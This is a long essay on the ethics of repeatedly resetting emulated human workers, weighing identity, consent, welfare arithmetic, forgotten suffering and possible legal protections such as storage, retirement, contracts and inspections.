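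### Five months, ten years and one day

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* that a choice between death and survival is too crude for beings with backups. He imagines Shriya, a conscious AI with humanlike feelings, who backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives from a backup made five months before. The new Shriya feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to a video-game character returning to a save point, and thinks it is so unlike ordinary death that it deserves a different word.

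Schwitzgebel then makes the backup older. If Shriya's last backup is ten years old, she comes back as she was at twenty-five instead of thirty-five. If it dates from age five, the restored child would probably grow into a very different person, and the accident would be much more like death. Nothing in the series marks a point where memory loss becomes death, so he suggests that both "death" and "same person" will become matters of degree.

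He also gives the restored Shriya an argument for the other side. She is accused of a crime that the original committed in July. She argues that if somebody had started her in March, alongside the original, nobody would blame her for what the original did, and that the only difference is that they started her later. If that argument clears her, it also suggests that Monday's lawyer and Tuesday's lawyer are two people.

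On Schwitzgebel's scale, losing one working day is close to nothing. People forget most of their ordinary days, though those days usually leave them with something, such as a bit of skill or a friendship. A day can also matter far more than its length suggests. If a lawyer settles a long quarrel with her sister over lunch on Monday and is reset that night, she will still be angry on Tuesday, even though her sister remembers that they made up.

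Repeated resets cause a loss that a single accident doesn't. Over ten years of 250 working days, the firm would reset the lawyer 2,500 times. Each instance would lose at most a day, but the lawyer would never accumulate ten years of experience. Shriya can retake her knitting course, whereas a lawyer who starts every morning from the same snapshot would never get past the first lesson. A worker who makes spurs avoids this, because she carries on with her own life and loses only what the spurs experience.

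The total loss depends on how one views a reset. Suppose the lawyer in the snapshot has lived 35 years, or about 12,800 days, and an employer resets a million copies a day. If losing a day of memory counts as losing 1/12,800 of a life, the resets destroy the equivalent of about 78 lives daily. Someone who thinks each copy is a separate person would count a million deaths a day. Someone who thinks that forgetting an ordinary day does no harm might count no loss, however many copies there are.

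These views also differ on which of an employer's practices is worst. In an earlier example, an employer trained a thousand copies, kept the best and erased the other 999. If the training took three years, each erased copy would lose about 1,100 times as much as a copy erased after a day, and together they would lose roughly as much as the million workers who are reset daily lose in one day. If harm grows faster than the time lost, because three years change a person's character as well as her memories, erasing the trainees would be worse. Anyone who counts deaths would find one day's resets about a thousand times worse.

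The proportional figures are only an illustration, and Schwitzgebel gives no formula. But his approach gives an employer a reason to keep runs short if it is going to erase the workers. It also explains why erasing a worker after years of training seems much worse than erasing one who loses only an afternoon.

### Agreeing to be the temporary copy

Holden Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes the choice from the copy's side. A digital person with a deadline hires a company to make a temporary copy, and only half listens to the explanation. The next morning they wake alone in a pleasant hotel room, join a video call and see themselves on the screen. The person on the screen tells them that they are the temporary copy and asks them to write the first half of a report. Afterwards the copy will have dinner with their favourite people and then go to sleep.

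"I still think this might be dying", the copy says. The original replies that an ordinary night might be the same. Perhaps people stop existing when they lose consciousness, and a new person with the same body and memories wakes up in the morning. The original says the only difference here is that one day's memories will be missing. That difference is larger than the original makes it sound, because the person who wakes up won't be able to continue from where the copy stopped, as they could after an ordinary night, and will remember writing the other half of the report, not the copy's.

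At first the copy has very little choice. If they refuse to work, they lose the dinner, spend the day in the hotel and come to the same end that night. The original offers two alternatives only if the copy still refuses. The copy can do the work and then retire to a slower community, which costs the original extra. Or they can stay at normal speed as something like an identical twin, but then neither may ever make a temporary copy again, because they will have shown they aren't suited to it.

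Karnofsky wrote the person as inattentive to make the scene more vivid, and expects that most people would think the conversation through before copying themselves. But imagining it beforehand isn't quite the same as living through it. The person in the sketch agreed to have a copy, but had pictured themselves as the one who stayed. The lawyer could make the same mistake at eight on Monday, when she still has both futures ahead of her.

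### When employers choose workers who don't mind

The last option in Karnofsky's sketch removes people who object from the pool of future temporary copies. Bostrom's employers would do the same on a large scale when they chose their templates. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* points out that it hardly matters whether the relaxed view of deletion is true, because some emulations will hold it and they will be the ones who volunteer. In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson similarly expects short-term copies to see their ending as forgetting because this helps them get along.

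The workers' calm is therefore almost no evidence about whether a reset is a death or a loss of memory, because an employer who hires only people who don't mind resets will have a calm workforce either way. One of the people McKenzie and colleagues surveyed remarked that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, stay enthusiastic. Adding more copies of the lawyer doesn't strengthen the evidence, since even a million of them would express one person's opinion.

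Their agreement might still count as consent, because people can validly agree to things without having the right theory of personal identity. Employers choose people for unusual jobs partly by temperament, and divers' consent is no less real because their company turned away everyone who panics under water. Everyone's attitudes have causes they didn't choose, and picking someone who already holds a view doesn't cause her to hold it. If only people who dreaded being reset could validly agree to it, the only acceptable workers would be those who suffered most from it. Hanson expected in 1994 that evolved values would lead most emulations to value life even when it was hard or short, and a worker like that might sincerely prefer eight hours of life to none.

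But a diver can change her mind in the boat. If the lawyer decides at three o'clock that she wants to go on living and the firm erases her anyway, the next copy will come from a snapshot taken before she objected, and will be as willing as ever. A firm with forty snapshots could test them all and use the one whose copies never object. Her agreement would then show little more than that the firm had selected for it. The choice at three o'clock is also no longer "eight hours or none", because she already exists and the firm could pause her, retire her or let her carry on.

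Willingness to be deleted can be trained as well as selected for, and Shulman suggests using experiments in training to strengthen it in emulations. He adds that even a person who cared only about her own later selves would have a reason to do this to them. If she makes two copies and cares equally about both, she gets more of what she wants when each copy cares as much about the other as about itself. She would at least be shaping her own successors, but the copies would have to live with the result without having had a say in it. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), expects people to copy the most robot-like humans. If workers are chosen because they rarely refuse anything, their agreement would mean very little.

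The value of the lawyer's agreement depends more on what the firm would do if she said no than on whether it picked her for her easy-going views. If the firm would let her retire, her agreement still means something, but if it would erase her anyway, agreeing makes no difference to what happens to her.

Whose consent is needed depends on whether a reset is a loss of memory or a death. If it is a loss of memory, the lawyer at eight in the morning can agree to it for herself, much as a patient agrees to a sedative that will leave her with no memory of an operation. If it is a death, she would be agreeing to someone else's death, and only the instance facing erasure at four could consent. An employer who doesn't know which view is right would have to ask at both times and accept a refusal at four, even if the lawyer had signed an agreement before the copying.

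## Would resets reduce suffering or multiply it?

Whether or not erasing the lawyer at four o'clock kills her, she has already lived through eight hours of work that may have been good or bad for her. Resetting affects both how such hours feel and how many there are.

On the hopeful view, resets spare workers the worst parts of a working life. In the main run-length example, a maintained lawyer is down to 40% of her best by the end of a twelve-hour day, while the firm resets each copy when she is still at 80%. No copy has to keep working through the last eight hours as she tires, and none works long enough to burn out or become depressed. Short breaks improve how people feel more than how they perform, so resets might also do more for workers' comfort than for their output. Each copy also remembers a holiday and a good night's sleep, and as far as she can tell her life is going well.

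The copies all remember the same leisure, which was lived only once. Suppose the template has a week's holiday and is awake for 112 hours of it. If the firm then starts a million copies who each work four hours, they do four million hours of work for 112 hours of holiday, or about 0.4 seconds of holiday per copy. Remembering the holiday may put each copy in a better mood, but that benefit is already counted in how her working hours feel. Each copy also has no evening to look forward to, which may make the same work feel worse than it did to the template.

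### Three days of hardware time

A rough calculation shows how these two effects compare. Suppose an hour scores zero if it is no better or worse for the lawyer than dreamless sleep, and an hour of her evening at home scores +3. These scores are invented, since nobody can reliably measure welfare on such a scale, even in humans.

Over three days, a maintained lawyer on twelve-hour days uses 72 hours of hardware time. She works for 36 hours, sleeps for 24 and has 12 hours of leisure, which contribute 36 points. The same hardware could run 16 reset copies for four hours each, with half an hour for each restart. Together they would work for 64 hours and have no leisure. The table assumes restarts are entirely loading time, when no copy is running and nobody feels anything.

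| Score of a fresh copy's working hour | Reset copies | Maintained lawyer, if her working hours feel the same | Maintained lawyer, if tiredness takes a point off her average working hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +128 | +108 | +72 |
| +1 | +64 | +72 | +36 |
| 0 | 0 | +36 | 0 |
| −1 | −64 | 0 | −36 |
| −2 | −128 | −36 | −72 |

If working hours feel the same to a fresh copy and the maintained lawyer, resets do better only when each working hour scores above about 1.3. Mildly pleasant work isn't enough, because the maintained lawyer's evenings are more pleasant. If tiredness makes her working hours a point worse on average, resets do better whenever a fresh copy's work is pleasant at all. When a fresh copy's work is unpleasant, resets do worse in every row, because they spend more of the hardware time on it.

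The comparison changes if the amount of work is fixed. In three days the maintained lawyer produces 25.2 hours' worth of fresh work. Seven reset copies would produce the same amount in 28 working hours instead of 36. At −2 an hour they would score −56, which is worse than −36 but better than −72, so resets could reduce suffering if long days are hard on her. But the firm would have 40 hours of hardware time left over, and in the competitive market that all the proposals assume, somebody would use it to run more copies.

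Adding up points also hides who gets them. A maintained lawyer who has a miserable Tuesday goes home to dinner afterward, but a reset copy gets nothing in return for the same day. The template's holiday makes up for the copy's suffering only if the two count as the same person.

### Would the most productive mood be a pleasant one?

The result therefore depends mostly on how a working hour feels. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of *Superintelligence*, warns against judging this by imagining oneself in the job. Owners could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, so they would choose whichever mood made it most productive. Owners who couldn't edit a brain could still select a mood by choosing between snapshots. If a firm tests forty snapshots and keeps the one that drafts best, every copy will start work in that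 snapshot's mood. An office full of reset copies might therefore be almost entirely cheerful or almost entirely miserable, rather than a mixture like a human office.

Human surveys give some reason for hope. Bostrom reports that people worldwide rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and that their recent feelings average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has generally been useful to human minds, it might also be useful to emulated ones. He thinks this inference is weak, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers might not help a modified emulation in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have spread partly because it signaled to others that a person was healthy and doing well. An employer who can measure a worker's output directly doesn't need that signal, except perhaps in jobs where customers like a cheerful voice.

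Bostrom worries that anxious workers might be the most productive, partly because joyful people may waste energy or be prone to flights of fancy that most employers wouldn't want. In his grimmest example, a worker is running on a steep treadmill, and her next break is 49 years away and will also be her death. A reset copy would have to wait only four hours, but another copy would immediately take her place.

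Bostrom also gives a brighter picture, in which emulations needn't suffer injury or disease, and virtual surroundings cost so little that workers could have mountaintop palaces or a place beside a lagoon. He says the emulation economy could be close to paradise if the best state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness". In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, Hanson also said that emulations would have no pain, hunger or sickness unless they wanted them. Another participant objected that if comfort distracted workers at all, those who cared about their surroundings would lose out to those who didn't. Hanson replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Pleasant surroundings don't guarantee a pleasant state of mind, though, because a worker fixated on avoiding mistakes may hardly notice them.

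In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan points out that Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, yet predicts the copies' behaviour from what people in general do. Caplan thinks employers would pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. If such people are content, their copies' working hours might score well above zero. But employers would be selecting for lack of complaint, and people can be unhappy for years without complaining.

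Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't threaten emulations with pain. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate workers well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers tried it, and that fear of execution motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists. His two arguments are in tension, because an employer who has found contented workaholics has little need to frighten them. Threats make more sense for skilled but unwilling workers, and an employer who can copy anyone has less reason to use such workers.

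No experiment can yet show how an emulation's working hours would feel, but researchers have asked experts about digital minds in general. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists in early 2025, and 52 of them answered a question about the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. One in five expected a net negative. Optimists suggested that developers might design minds to enjoy their tasks and that happier minds might be more productive, while pessimists mentioned monotonous work, mistreatment and a lack of legal protection.

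These answers are weak evidence about emulated lawyers. Caviola and Saad told the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, whereas an emulation would have a human capacity for boredom and pain that nobody had designed. They also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds important.

### Does forgetting a bad day undo it?

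A digital lawyer restored from a snapshot starts Tuesday in good spirits whatever happened on Monday, but the reset may not cancel Monday's suffering. Doctors face a similar question about whether forgotten suffering still counts when they give patients drugs that block memory.

*Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department* (Andreassen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) followed 103 patients at a Danish hospital, most of whom needed a fracture set or a dislocated joint put back. Staff saw signs of pain, such as moaning or grimacing, in 41% of the patients. All but two patients said afterwards that they remembered no pain, and staff rated every procedure a success for everyone involved.

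Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, studied 1,043 surgical patients in Belgium. When anaesthetists injected propofol, a drug that can burn as it enters the vein, 65% of the patients reacted, but only 9.8% remembered pain the next day. Bellouni and colleagues suggest that a grimace may be only a reflex, and that the memory may matter more to patients than the brief pain itself. But those who did remember typically rated the pain at 7 out of 10, and they had reacted about as often as those who forgot, so some of those who forgot may have felt it just as badly.

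Reflexes can't easily explain why some patients under anaesthesia respond to instructions. *General Anesthesia* describes a test in which a tourniquet keeps the paralysing drug out of one forearm, so a patient who is aware can squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when asked. The University of Sydney (2022) reports an international study of 338 patients in which about one in ten responded to commands after doctors had inserted a breathing tube. None remembered the commands. According to Medical Brief, about half of the 37 patients who responded signalled that they were in pain.

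Medicine doesn't treat forgetting pain as a substitute for relieving it. *Dexmedetomidine versus Midazolam in Procedural Sedation* reports a generally accepted view that doctors should never sedate conscious patients without also giving them pain relief. Midazolam, a common sedative that blocks memory, can make pain feel worse. In practice, however, *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* notes that pain relief during conscious sedation is often incomplete.

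People might discount forgotten pain partly because it is in the past. Savulescu, in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, retells a case of Parfit's in which a patient has an excruciating operation without anaesthetic and then takes a drug that erases the memory. In Parfit's original, the patient wakes up unsure whether he had ten hours of pain yesterday or will have one hour later today, and he hopes it was the ten hours. His preference shows how much people care about getting pain over with, not that the ten hours weren't bad while he was living through them. The day before, he would surely have chosen the single hour. *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear* argues that a patient has just as much reason to fear a painful procedure if she expects to forget it. On that view, a digital lawyer who knows in the morning that her firm will spend the day threatening her has good reason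 to dread it, even if the copy restored the next day will know nothing about it.

A reset does prevent whatever harm the memory would have done later. If a client screams at Monday's lawyer, no copy lies awake on Monday night thinking about it. A reset also prevents anything good from coming of a bad experience. According to the review of sedatives, people can overcome a fear of dentists by gradual exposure, but not if a drug makes them forget each visit. A lawyer who is terrified of hearings would likewise be terrified at every hearing, however many her earlier copies had got through.

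Anyone who thinks forgotten suffering doesn't count needs a reason to count forgotten pleasure, since the firm erases both. Ignoring both would change the −128 and the +128 for reset copies to zero each. The hopeful case depends on pleasant working hours having value even though no later copy remembers them.

### Does the same hour count twice?

Copies started from one snapshot may have exactly the same experience if they also receive the same inputs and random numbers. Copies with different clients would soon diverge, but their first few minutes might match if each one woke to the same greeting. An owner who re-ran a copy's morning from the records to find out what the copy knew would repeat the whole morning's experience. If a million copies share the same first five minutes, the total is about 83,000 hours of experience if each repetition counts separately, or five minutes if identical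 experiences count only once.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would be less serious if an identical brain already existed elsewhere. He finds this hard to believe. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause or prevent any pain, because every possible pain would already exist.

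Bostrom found only one published defender of Unification, the philosopher Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains on an operating table receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps matching parts between them until each brain is made entirely of the other's original parts. Zuboff argued that no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that there were two separate but identical streams of experience throughout, however one describes the swap.

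He also considers when one mind becomes two, by imagining a computer whose wires are all split down the middle, with the halves insulated from each other. He concludes that there are two minds once each half could respond to different inputs on its own. By that test, reset copies who shared some stored data to save memory would still be separate minds, as long as each could react to her own client. He argues that when the separation is partial or unreliable, the amount of experience can be a fraction.

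Even if repeated experiences are separate, they might not be equally valuable. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines running Alice's emulated life many times, identically and in isolation from the rest of the world. "Replication futility" is the intuition that the later runs add nothing. A weaker intuition, "replication inferiority", is that they add less than the same number of different lives would. Kent sees little reason to treat runs in sequence differently from runs side by side. He also argues that tiny differences, such as a slightly different shade in one pixel of Alice's vision, can't restore much value to a repetition. So if repetition makes runs less valuable, this applies to nearly identical runs too, and an employer of reset workers might have many of those.

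Kent assumes that Alice's life is worth living, and his intuitions are less convincing when applied to suffering. A world with a billion different happy people may seem better than one with a billion identical happy people, because variety is worth having. But few people would say that a second identical hour of agony is less bad because it lacks variety. If repeated pleasures count for less and repeated pains count in full, resets look considerably worse. Suppose each of 16 nearly identical runs has three good hours at +2 and one bad hour at −3. The total is +48 if every hour counts, but −42 if the good hours count for only one run and the bad hours count for all 16.

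Applying this discount to real workers would require a measure of how similar two runs are, and Kent doesn't have one. He warns that people could misuse such a measure to devalue human groups they disliked, and suggests treating any two existing humans as too different for the discount to apply. The lawyer's copies share 35 years of memories, but their four hours of work can be quite different if one drafts a shipping contract while another calms a furious client.

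### Counting workers or counting hours

A related question is how many individuals there are when one mind runs many times. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem for language models. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a hypothetical agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. The paper proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that standard, a thousand fresh copies of the lawyer who all wanted the same things might be a single agent.

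Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, apply a similar idea to welfare. They treat each running copy as a separate possible subject, but hold that copies with the same goals and commitments share the same interests. If welfare consists in achieving one's goals, the interests at stake don't grow in proportion to the number of copies, although they do grow as the copies diverge. Suppose every copy of the lawyer wants her daughter to finish university. A million copies with that wish would have one interest between them, and resetting any of them wouldn't harm that interest. A copy who wanted to go on living herself would have a separate interest, because Yoshizawa and Kanai allow that an agent may care about its own run. They also accept that if welfare depends on experience, each run may have to count separately.

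The number of workers therefore matters less to the welfare comparison than it might seem. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* distinguishes counting individuals from measuring their cognitive work, welfare or effect on society, and notes that copying makes individuals especially hard to count. The scores in the three-day example avoid that difficulty by adding up hours of experience. Suppose the firm takes the snapshot while the lawyer has a headache that will last another hour. If Duplication is true, a million copies would then have a million hours of headache in total, even if they were legally one agent.

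## What could protect a worker that can be reset?

Suppose the lawyer's work makes her miserable without slowing her down. Her owner has no financial reason to change the work, and tomorrow's copy won't remember being miserable. Any protection would have to come from the law, from terms she set before the copying, or from someone outside the firm who monitors how she is treated.

### Storing copies instead of deleting them

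The mildest rule would let the firm stop a copy at any time but not destroy her. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend something similar for today's most advanced AI systems. Ideally, developers would save the full state of every instance when they end it, so that it could later be revived and given a better existence. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of an AI's running budget on this. Storage would also allow a mistreated worker to be compensated years later.

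At the prices in the earlier worked example, the lawyer's four-hour run and restart cost $450,000. A storage budget of 0.1% of that would be $450, enough to keep a full copy of her on disk for only about four hours.

As a cheaper fallback, Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping only the starting snapshot and a record of her inputs, from which somebody could recompute her final state. If her senses took in 10 megabytes a second, four hours of input would come to 144 gigabytes, which would cost $450 to store for 13 years. The firm would also have to keep every old template, but it could spread that expense over many copies. But reviving her would put her through the same four hours again, including any threats the firm had made.

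An owner could keep the files, as a storage rule requires, and never run them again. He could also delete them quietly or go bankrupt. Schwitzgebel argues in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* that deleting somebody's backup wrongs her even if nobody notices and she never needs it, though he leaves open how serious the wrong is. A stored copy of the lawyer couldn't complain, so somebody else would have to hold the files or check regularly that they still existed.

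Storage can also be a way to put off hard decisions. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg said early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers would have a duty to look after. He said it was uncertain whether researchers could simply store them. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he worries about many emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

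AI companies have taken a step in this direction. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But preserving a model doesn't preserve its instances. Like the lawyer's template, the weights contain nothing from any particular conversation. To preserve an instance of a language model, a company would also have to keep the text the instance had worked on and any random numbers it had used.

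### What a slow retirement costs

Retirement would give a copy something to look forward to and let her go on living if she objected to being erased. Hanson calls slow retirement very cheap. A retiree running at a thousandth of working speed needs a thousandth of the computing, but she still needs storage for her state.

| | Working copy at human speed | Retiree at a thousandth of that speed |
|---|---|---|
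| Computing, per clock hour | $100,000 | $100 |
| Disk storage, per clock hour | Little by comparison | $110 |
| Total per clock hour | About $100,000 | $210 |
| Subjective time in a calendar year | 8,760 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Cost per subjective hour | About $100,000 | $210,000 |

One working copy therefore costs as much as about 480 retirees. But a retiree is cheap only because she experiences so little in a year. Each hour she experiences costs twice as much as an hour at full speed, because it takes longer to run and the owner pays for storage the whole time.

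Retirees also accumulate. If the firm resets the lawyer every four and a half hours and retires each copy, it will have 480 retirees after three months, and together they will cost as much as the working copy. Even if storage were free, their cost would match the working copy's after a thousand runs, or about six months. A worker running at a thousand times human speed would complete a thousand runs in four and a half hours.

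A slow retiree also depends on her host for a very long time, because she needs a thousand calendar years to live one subjective year. Hanson warns that instability in the emulation civilisation would limit her lifespan. He roughly estimates that the whole emulation era might last only a year or two, and in that time she would live between 9 and 18 hours.

Her owner could evade the promise by slowing her further, since she would notice only by checking an outside clock. A minimum speed would prevent this. Sandberg raised the question of "time-rate rights", such as a right to live in real time, in a talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Random Rights Are Bad* that compulsory rights can remove options emulations would have chosen. If the law required real time for an emulation who would otherwise run a thousand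 times slower, running her would cost a thousand times as much, and perhaps nobody would create her.

A short retirement at full speed might be a better compromise. Suppose every copy gets three hours off before she ends, like the dinner in Karnofsky's sketch. If her performance declines by five points an hour and a restart takes half an hour, the working run that maximizes output per hardware hour lengthens from four hours to nearly nine, and that output falls from 0.80 to 0.56. The owner loses 30% of the output but still gets far more than the 0.35 from a maintained worker on twelve-hour days. The copy, however, works a longer day before her time off.

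### Terms agreed before the copying

A worker has the most bargaining power before the firm has a copy of her. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson imagines terms under which a copy starts life with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay to live. He thinks ordinary property rights and contracts would handle most of this, as they do for human workers.

A fictional contract shows what such terms might look like. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, set in 2040, is about an emulation called LoadBear, who lets anybody download and run him because he wants as many backups as possible. In return, whoever starts a copy has to accept several conditions:

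- The copy owes a reasonable debt for his running costs, and gets either a fair chance to pay it off or his freedom.
- The owner may slow him down but may not torture him, or edit his mind without permission except in a few cases that a recognised third party has verified.
- Restoring him to an earlier state requires his prior consent, because it is much the same as deleting the active copy.
- An owner who no longer wants him should pause and store him, or find somebody else who will.
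- He must have uncensored contact with at least one outside body, such as the Government of Canada or a network of his other copies.

The contract relies mainly on LoadBear's refusal to cooperate with anybody who breaks it. That might work for a copy who runs for years, but it would work less well for one who runs for four hours, because the owner can start again with a copy who hasn't yet discovered the breach.

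The storage term would also be expensive for short runs. Renting LoadBear costs at least $1.60 per working hour, and a disk large enough to hold him costs about $200. Storing each copy after four hours of work would cost about 31 times as much as the work. The terms best suit workers an owner intends to keep.

An owner could get around the consent term by experimenting on copies of the worker. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could use exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. An owner could try a thousand ways of asking for consent to a reset and keep whichever one always worked. Even without such experiments, it is doubtful whether consent is valid when employers select workers for their willingness.

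The outside contact could be fake too, because the owner controls everything a copy sees and hears. A secret password wouldn't help, since an owner with the whole file could find it there. The contact protects LoadBear only if the outside body expects to hear from him and investigates when it doesn't. In the story, 2,387 copies are running and another 182, about 7% of the total, have failed to check in, but nobody can count the copies whose owners never announced them.

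It is also unclear whether Tuesday's copy of the lawyer could claim a bonus that the firm promised Monday's copy before erasing her. Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would need updating to cover cases where one party is copied. Until then, the lawyer would be safer with terms that her clan or a trustee could enforce for her.

### A right to stop

Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide. In 2010, George Dvorsky, who writes about future technology, proposed a list of rights that starts with the right not to be shut down against one's will. A reset worker would need both rights, because she might want to die at ten o'clock to escape hours she can't bear, or to refuse to be shut down at four.

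If a copy had the right to stop early, her owner would lose very little. In the main run-length example, a copy who quits as soon as she starts wastes half an hour of hardware time, which could have produced 24 minutes' worth of fresh work. Later resignations waste less. The right therefore lets a single copy leave but gives her almost no bargaining power. It also doesn't protect later copies, because the firm can load the same snapshot and put another copy through the same morning.

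The right to resign would protect the whole series of copies only if resignations affected the snapshot. A law might forbid the firm to reuse a snapshot once a certain share of its copies had quit, until an outside investigator had found out why. With a million copies a day, one resignation in a thousand would give investigators a thousand cases a day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind see the effects of later changes and then approve or veto them. The lawyer could have a similar veto. Before each month's copying, an instance from her original snapshot would read about the previous month and decide whether to allow more copies.

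An owner could evade these safeguards by choosing a snapshot of a worker who never quits, however bad she feels. This is a reason not to make protection depend on the worker asking for it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that people should try not to create minds that would probably be unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to exist. They want digital minds to spend nearly all their subjective time above the point where experience becomes bad, and none of it far below.

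The right to refuse a reset would be much more expensive. If every copy refused, the firm would have to maintain or retire them all.

### Records that survive a reset

A lasting record would make up for what the worker forgets. Hanson expects emulations to record their lives in sound and video, to want reliable histories of their copying, and to use archived copies in court to establish what somebody knew or intended. The lawyer could also spend the last five minutes of each run writing to her clan about her day, which would reduce the firm's output by about 2%.

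The firm could coach her, alter the letter, or leave some runs unrecorded. To catch this, Bostrom and Shulman propose something like a child protection service for digital minds, with the power to look inside private computers. The inspector could be a digital mind who forgets everything after reporting, like Hanson's police spurs, which would protect the privacy of the people inspected. Its source code could be published so that everyone could check it.

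Random inspections would work much better on large employers than on small ones. Suppose inspectors check one run in a hundred, and a firm mistreats the worker in one run in ten. If the firm has a million runs, inspectors would see about a thousand cases. A firm that resets one lawyer on 250 days a year would be checked two or three times that year and have about a 23% chance of getting caught.

Inspectors also have to know where the computers are. A digital lawyer who needs 50,000 GPUs would be hard to hide, but LoadBear runs on about $20,000 of memory and $60 of processors. As emulation gets cheaper, secret copies become easier to keep.

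Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed strict privacy for emulations, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. He also suggested encryption and tamper-resistant machines, which would make it harder for an owner to secretly copy or edit a digital worker. However, encryption could also keep inspectors out.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) objects that the people enforcing such rules would be as fallible and self-interested as the owners. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulations pay competing protection agencies, or choose their citizenship, so that somebody profits from treating them well. But a worker who restarts every four hours may have no income and can't remember that her agency let her down last week, so her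 clan would have to buy the protection.

Chomanski also proposed, for emulated animals, that outsiders could sue on an emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages. This may suit the lawyer better, because she wouldn't have to remember anything, provided the outsiders could access the records. Chomanski admits that such plaintiffs would profit from abuse, and suggests that liability insurers might help limit the problem.

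### When another country has no rules

Shulman argues that competition could undermine any protection that costs money. If economies of emulations double every few weeks, a country whose workers accept deletion could soon become far richer and stronger than one that forbids it. The stricter country would then have to abandon its rules or risk domination. He adds that a society of self-sacrificing copies might be more willing to go to war. A first strike that destroyed the enemy but led to retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's own population would horrify people who cared about their own survival, but the copies could treat the loss as routine deletion.

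The objection is more serious for some rules than for others. Suppose the unregulated country doubles its economy every four weeks, and the regulated one starts at the same size but has its growth rate reduced in proportion to the output it gives up. This assumption is crude, but it shows how quickly small differences compound.

| Rule | Output given up | Size of the unregulated economy after a year, compared with the regulated one |
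|---|---|---|
| Spend 0.1% on storing records of each run | 0.1% | 1% larger |
| A five-minute report at the end of each run | 2% | 18% larger |
| Three hours off for every copy | 30% | 15 times as large |
| No resets, and twelve-hour days | 56% | 160 times as large |

A country could probably adopt the first two rules on its own and stay competitive, but it could hardly do so with the last two. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise the most ethically concerned countries and companies against adopting rules so burdensome that they fall behind, and prefer that many countries and companies act together.

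An agreement to limit resets requires a way to catch cheats. Shulman's arms inspectors would regularly return to a saved state and work in joint teams of copies from each country's lineage. Every member could raise the alarm independently, and messages would be short and public to prevent hidden codes. If the agreement used similar inspectors, it would depend on workers who are themselves reset.

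Chomanski's proposal suggests that competition between countries could also improve conditions, if emulations could move to wherever they were treated best and pay their taxes there. That could help the continuing lawyer, who can refuse to let anybody copy her in a country without protections. It wouldn't help a copy already running there, and other people might still agree to the terms she turned down.
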